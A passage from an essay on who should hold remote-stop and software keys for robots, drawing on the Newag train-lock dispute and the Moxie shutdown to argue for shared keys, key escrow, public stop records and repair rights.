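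Newag's explanations are hard to reconcile. Woźniak reports that the company suggested in December 2023 that competitors had tampered with the software, yet its lawsuit states that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. The change helps Newag in court. In Top System, the EU's highest court ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, which can include disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers changed only a setting, so they corrected no error and had no right to decompile anything.

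Newag has brought two lawsuits against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, one seeks $1.7 million for copyright violations and unlawful competition, and the other seeks $1.36 million for unlawful competition and infringement of personal rights. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. Neither court appears to have published a ruling.

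A separate criminal investigation by prosecutors in Kraków was still open in May 2025. Myrcha (2025), a secretary of state at the justice ministry, told parliament that February that one of its main aims was to identify who put the locking mechanisms into the software. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reported that three more trains had locked up, and that Newag at first refused to unlock them but then relented.

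The technical evidence that the locks existed is strong, but no court has established who wrote them or why. Even if Newag is right about everything, the railway had bought eleven trains without the software rights it needed to restart them after anyone else did a major service. A hospital that buys robots but only licenses their software could end up in the same position.

### Moxie

A maker can also fail its customers without bad intent. Embodied made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children aged five to ten. In December 2024 a funding round collapsed and Embodied announced that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) pointed out that parents would lose several hundred dollars and have to explain to their children why a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

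Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that their Moxie robot would probably stop working within days. Repairs and warranties would end, and the company could not offer refunds. Parents still paying in instalments would have to speak to their lender. The terms of service let the company end the service at any time without notice.

About four years of marketing had not prepared buyers for this. The maker had once said that 90% of the robot's processing took place on board, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. But Moxie could not work without something in the remaining 10%, so it depended completely on the servers. A buyer should ask what a robot can do with its network connection switched off, because the percentage of processing done on board is a poor guide to that.

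The FAQ also stated that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Some of the company's former engineers then built a replacement, OpenMoxie, which runs on the owner's computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned owners to install a final update before the company's servers shut down, which would happen by 30 January at the latest. An owner who did not use the robot that month could have missed the update. Those who installed it in time got no technical support or security fixes.

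Moxie had no remote lock against misuse. A robot that needed an expiring permit would fail even faster than Moxie did if its maker closed. With the 60-second permit described earlier, every robot would halt about a minute after the permit service went offline.

### When the owner is the misuser

Both cases are reasons to give the owner the keys, unless the owner wants to do harm. If the suspects in Cologne had held the only key, a remote stop would have needed their consent.

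The three-holder arithmetic changes once the owner's intentions are known. Suppose the owner wants to lift a limit in order to hurt someone. If any one holder can lift it, the owner succeeds every time. If two must agree, the owner needs one compromised partner, and the chance that at least one of the other two is compromised is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If the maker were the only key holder, it would be 5%. The maker alone therefore protects better against a bad owner than a two-out-of-three rule does. The rule protects better against a bad maker, because a maker with the only key can do as it likes, while under the rule it also needs a compromised partner. Sharing keys makes sense for a buyer or a legislator who does not know which party will be the problem.

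Owners also lose keys more easily than companies do. A hospital can keep a spare in a safe, but a person living alone may forget a password or die without telling anyone where it is. In a household, the person who set up the account may be an abusive partner. Giving the owner the only key can therefore give one family member power over another, and a second key holder outside the home would help protect against this.

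As with the other controls, none of these rules binds an owner who replaces the robot's computer.

### What a public authority can add

A regulator is a natural third key holder because it has no repair business to protect and does not own the robot. Poland's experience suggests that it also needs clear powers. SPS told the national computer emergency team about the trains on 5 December 2022. The team briefed anti-corruption officers that month and the security agency in January 2023, and senior cybersecurity officials held a closed meeting in May. The public learned of the matter from press reports only in late 2023. For most of a year, officials knew of credible evidence that trains could lock themselves, while other railways and their passengers may not have known.

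In May 2025 Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure wrote that the state still had no legal means to order dangerous equipment to be removed from essential systems. The government was planning two new powers. The first would let it exclude a type of equipment that threatens national security, after technical tests and a ministerial decision that a court could review. The second would let the digital affairs minister order specific measures during a critical incident, with immediate effect, after an analysis that justifies them.

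The same split makes sense for robots. An immediate order is useful when an attack is spreading between machines, while a ban on a model can wait for tests and a hearing. A state that held stop keys to every robot would still attract intruders, and it could use the keys against a protest or a political opponent. This is another reason to give it only one key out of three. The American listing of foreign robots shows that governments also regard remote control in the wrong hands as a threat.

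### Keys for the day a maker fails

A maker could deposit its server software, documentation and signing keys with an outside body, which would release them if the maker went bankrupt or its servers stayed down for, say, 30 days. Aaron's *What Happens When Robots Die?* uses Moxie to argue for end-of-life standards in robotics, and such standards could include this kind of deposit.

Publishing the master key would be a mistake, because anyone could then sign altered software for every robot of that model. Depositing a separate hand-over order for each robot, telling that robot to accept a new key from its owner, would be safer. The robot must be able to carry out that order from the day of sale. Moxie robots needed an update first, and their owners had only weeks to install it. Someone should also test the deposit every year, because server software that was complete in 2026 may not work with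 the robots of 2029.

A deposited key is one more thing to steal, so the outside body could split it among three holders using Shamir's secret sharing. The hand-over is a harder problem because it leaves the owner as the only key holder. If the maker had signed a rule against driving into people, someone else has to take over that rule, perhaps a regulator or a company that buys the maker's business. Someone also has to supply security fixes, which depositing the key does not arrange.

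Some limits need no key holder after the sale. A low force cap, a stop button and a boundary stored on the robot keep working even if the maker's servers stop running. The hospital's robot can also check signed missions against a public key in its own memory, so a nurse could still send medicines to ward 4 during an outage. But nobody can revoke or correct an offline limit remotely. A technician has to visit to fix a wrong map, and a stolen tablet keeps its permissions until they expire. Giving tablets short-lived permissions that the hospital's own server renews would reduce that risk without involving the maker.

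### A public record of stops, with notice and appeal

Nobody outside Boston Dynamics can confirm whether it has ever disabled a customer's Spot. If makers had to enter every stop order in a public record, people could check. Each entry could give the type of reason for the stop, who ordered it, who confirmed it, and when it began and ended. Using a random number in place of the robot's identity code would avoid identifying patients and owners. The hash trees used for logs would show if anyone later removed an entry.

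Keeping the record should not delay an urgent stop. A robot could stop immediately but resume work if no entry appeared within an hour, which would give the key holder a reason to file one. Over time, the entries would show whether makers mostly stop robots to prevent injuries or to settle payment disputes.

Such a record would not have shown why the Polish trains stopped, because the conditions that immobilised them were already in the software and nobody had to send an order. Makers should therefore also declare every built-in condition that can immobilise a machine, and the law could treat an undeclared one as a defect. An inspector would still have to look for hidden conditions, as Dragon Sector did.

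Owners need to know why a robot has stopped and whom to call. In an emergency, this notice can only come after the shutdown. A dispute over an unpaid licence or an academic discount puts nobody in danger, so the maker could give 30 days' warning and leave the robot running until then.

A court is too slow to hear the first appeal. If a mistaken order stops the medicine rounds at two in the morning, a judgment six weeks later is of little use. The hospital needs a duty officer who can let the robot work under supervision, for example at walking pace with a porter beside it, until someone reviews the order. A misuser could also appeal, but would have to give a name and stay next to the robot.

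### Repair rights and China's rule on key parts

Repairers need manuals, diagnostic software, spare parts and the legal right to use them. Europe gives independent garages access to repair information for cars, but Newag argues that no such right exists for trains, and that a railway buying trains has to obtain the documents and a licence it can pass on to a workshop. Woźniak wants the law to require much the same for publicly funded machines, along with source code and permission to modify it. The two disagree about almost everything else, but a hospital could follow both by including these rights in the purchase contract, before it commits to a supplier.

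Legislators have begun to make consumer goods easier to repair. A 2024 EU directive requires makers of listed products, such as washing machines and phones, to repair them, and restricts software that impedes independent repair. The list does not include humanoids. The same year, Oregon passed a law against parts pairing, which makes a device reject parts its maker has not approved, in consumer electronics. According to Techdirt, the Polish trains also had this kind of lock.

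Makers usually defend such restrictions on safety grounds. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2021 that it had found little evidence to support these justifications for consumer products. The safety argument is stronger for a machine that can break someone's arm. A badly fitted joint sensor could make a robot push harder than its force limit allows, and someone planning to misuse the robot could replace its safety computer under the pretext of a repair.

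China's standard for humanoids addresses this risk by requiring three things when a key part is replaced: authorisation, a relinked identity code and a new test. Retesting is easy to defend because it catches mistakes as well as sabotage. Relinking the code helps investigators and could make stolen parts harder to sell.

The difficult step is authorisation, which has to come from the robot's "managing party", a term that Zhou does not explain. If that is the owner, the rule requires little more than the customer's permission. If it is the maker, an independent workshop has to ask a competitor for permission to finish a job, and SPS's experience shows how expensive a refusal could be. A public office would have less reason to refuse but might take longer.

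Approval delays alone could keep many robots out of service. If each of the roughly 28,000 robots with codes in June 2026 needed one key part a year and waited a week for approval, owners would lose 196,000 robot-days annually, equivalent to 537 robots sitting idle all year. The wait would disrupt a hospital with one delivery robot more than a factory with fifty.

The rule could keep most of its benefits with fewer drawbacks. The authority could approve workshops in advance instead of each repair, and publish the tests so that any approved workshop can run them. It could allow refusals only for stated reasons, such as a stolen part or a failed test, and treat a request as approved if it gets no answer within a day. Prior approval by two key holders would then be necessary only for the few parts that enforce the limits: the safety computer, the recorder and the chip that stores the keys. A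 workshop could replace a worn wheel motor on Friday evening, then enter the new code and do the test before the robot carries medicines again.
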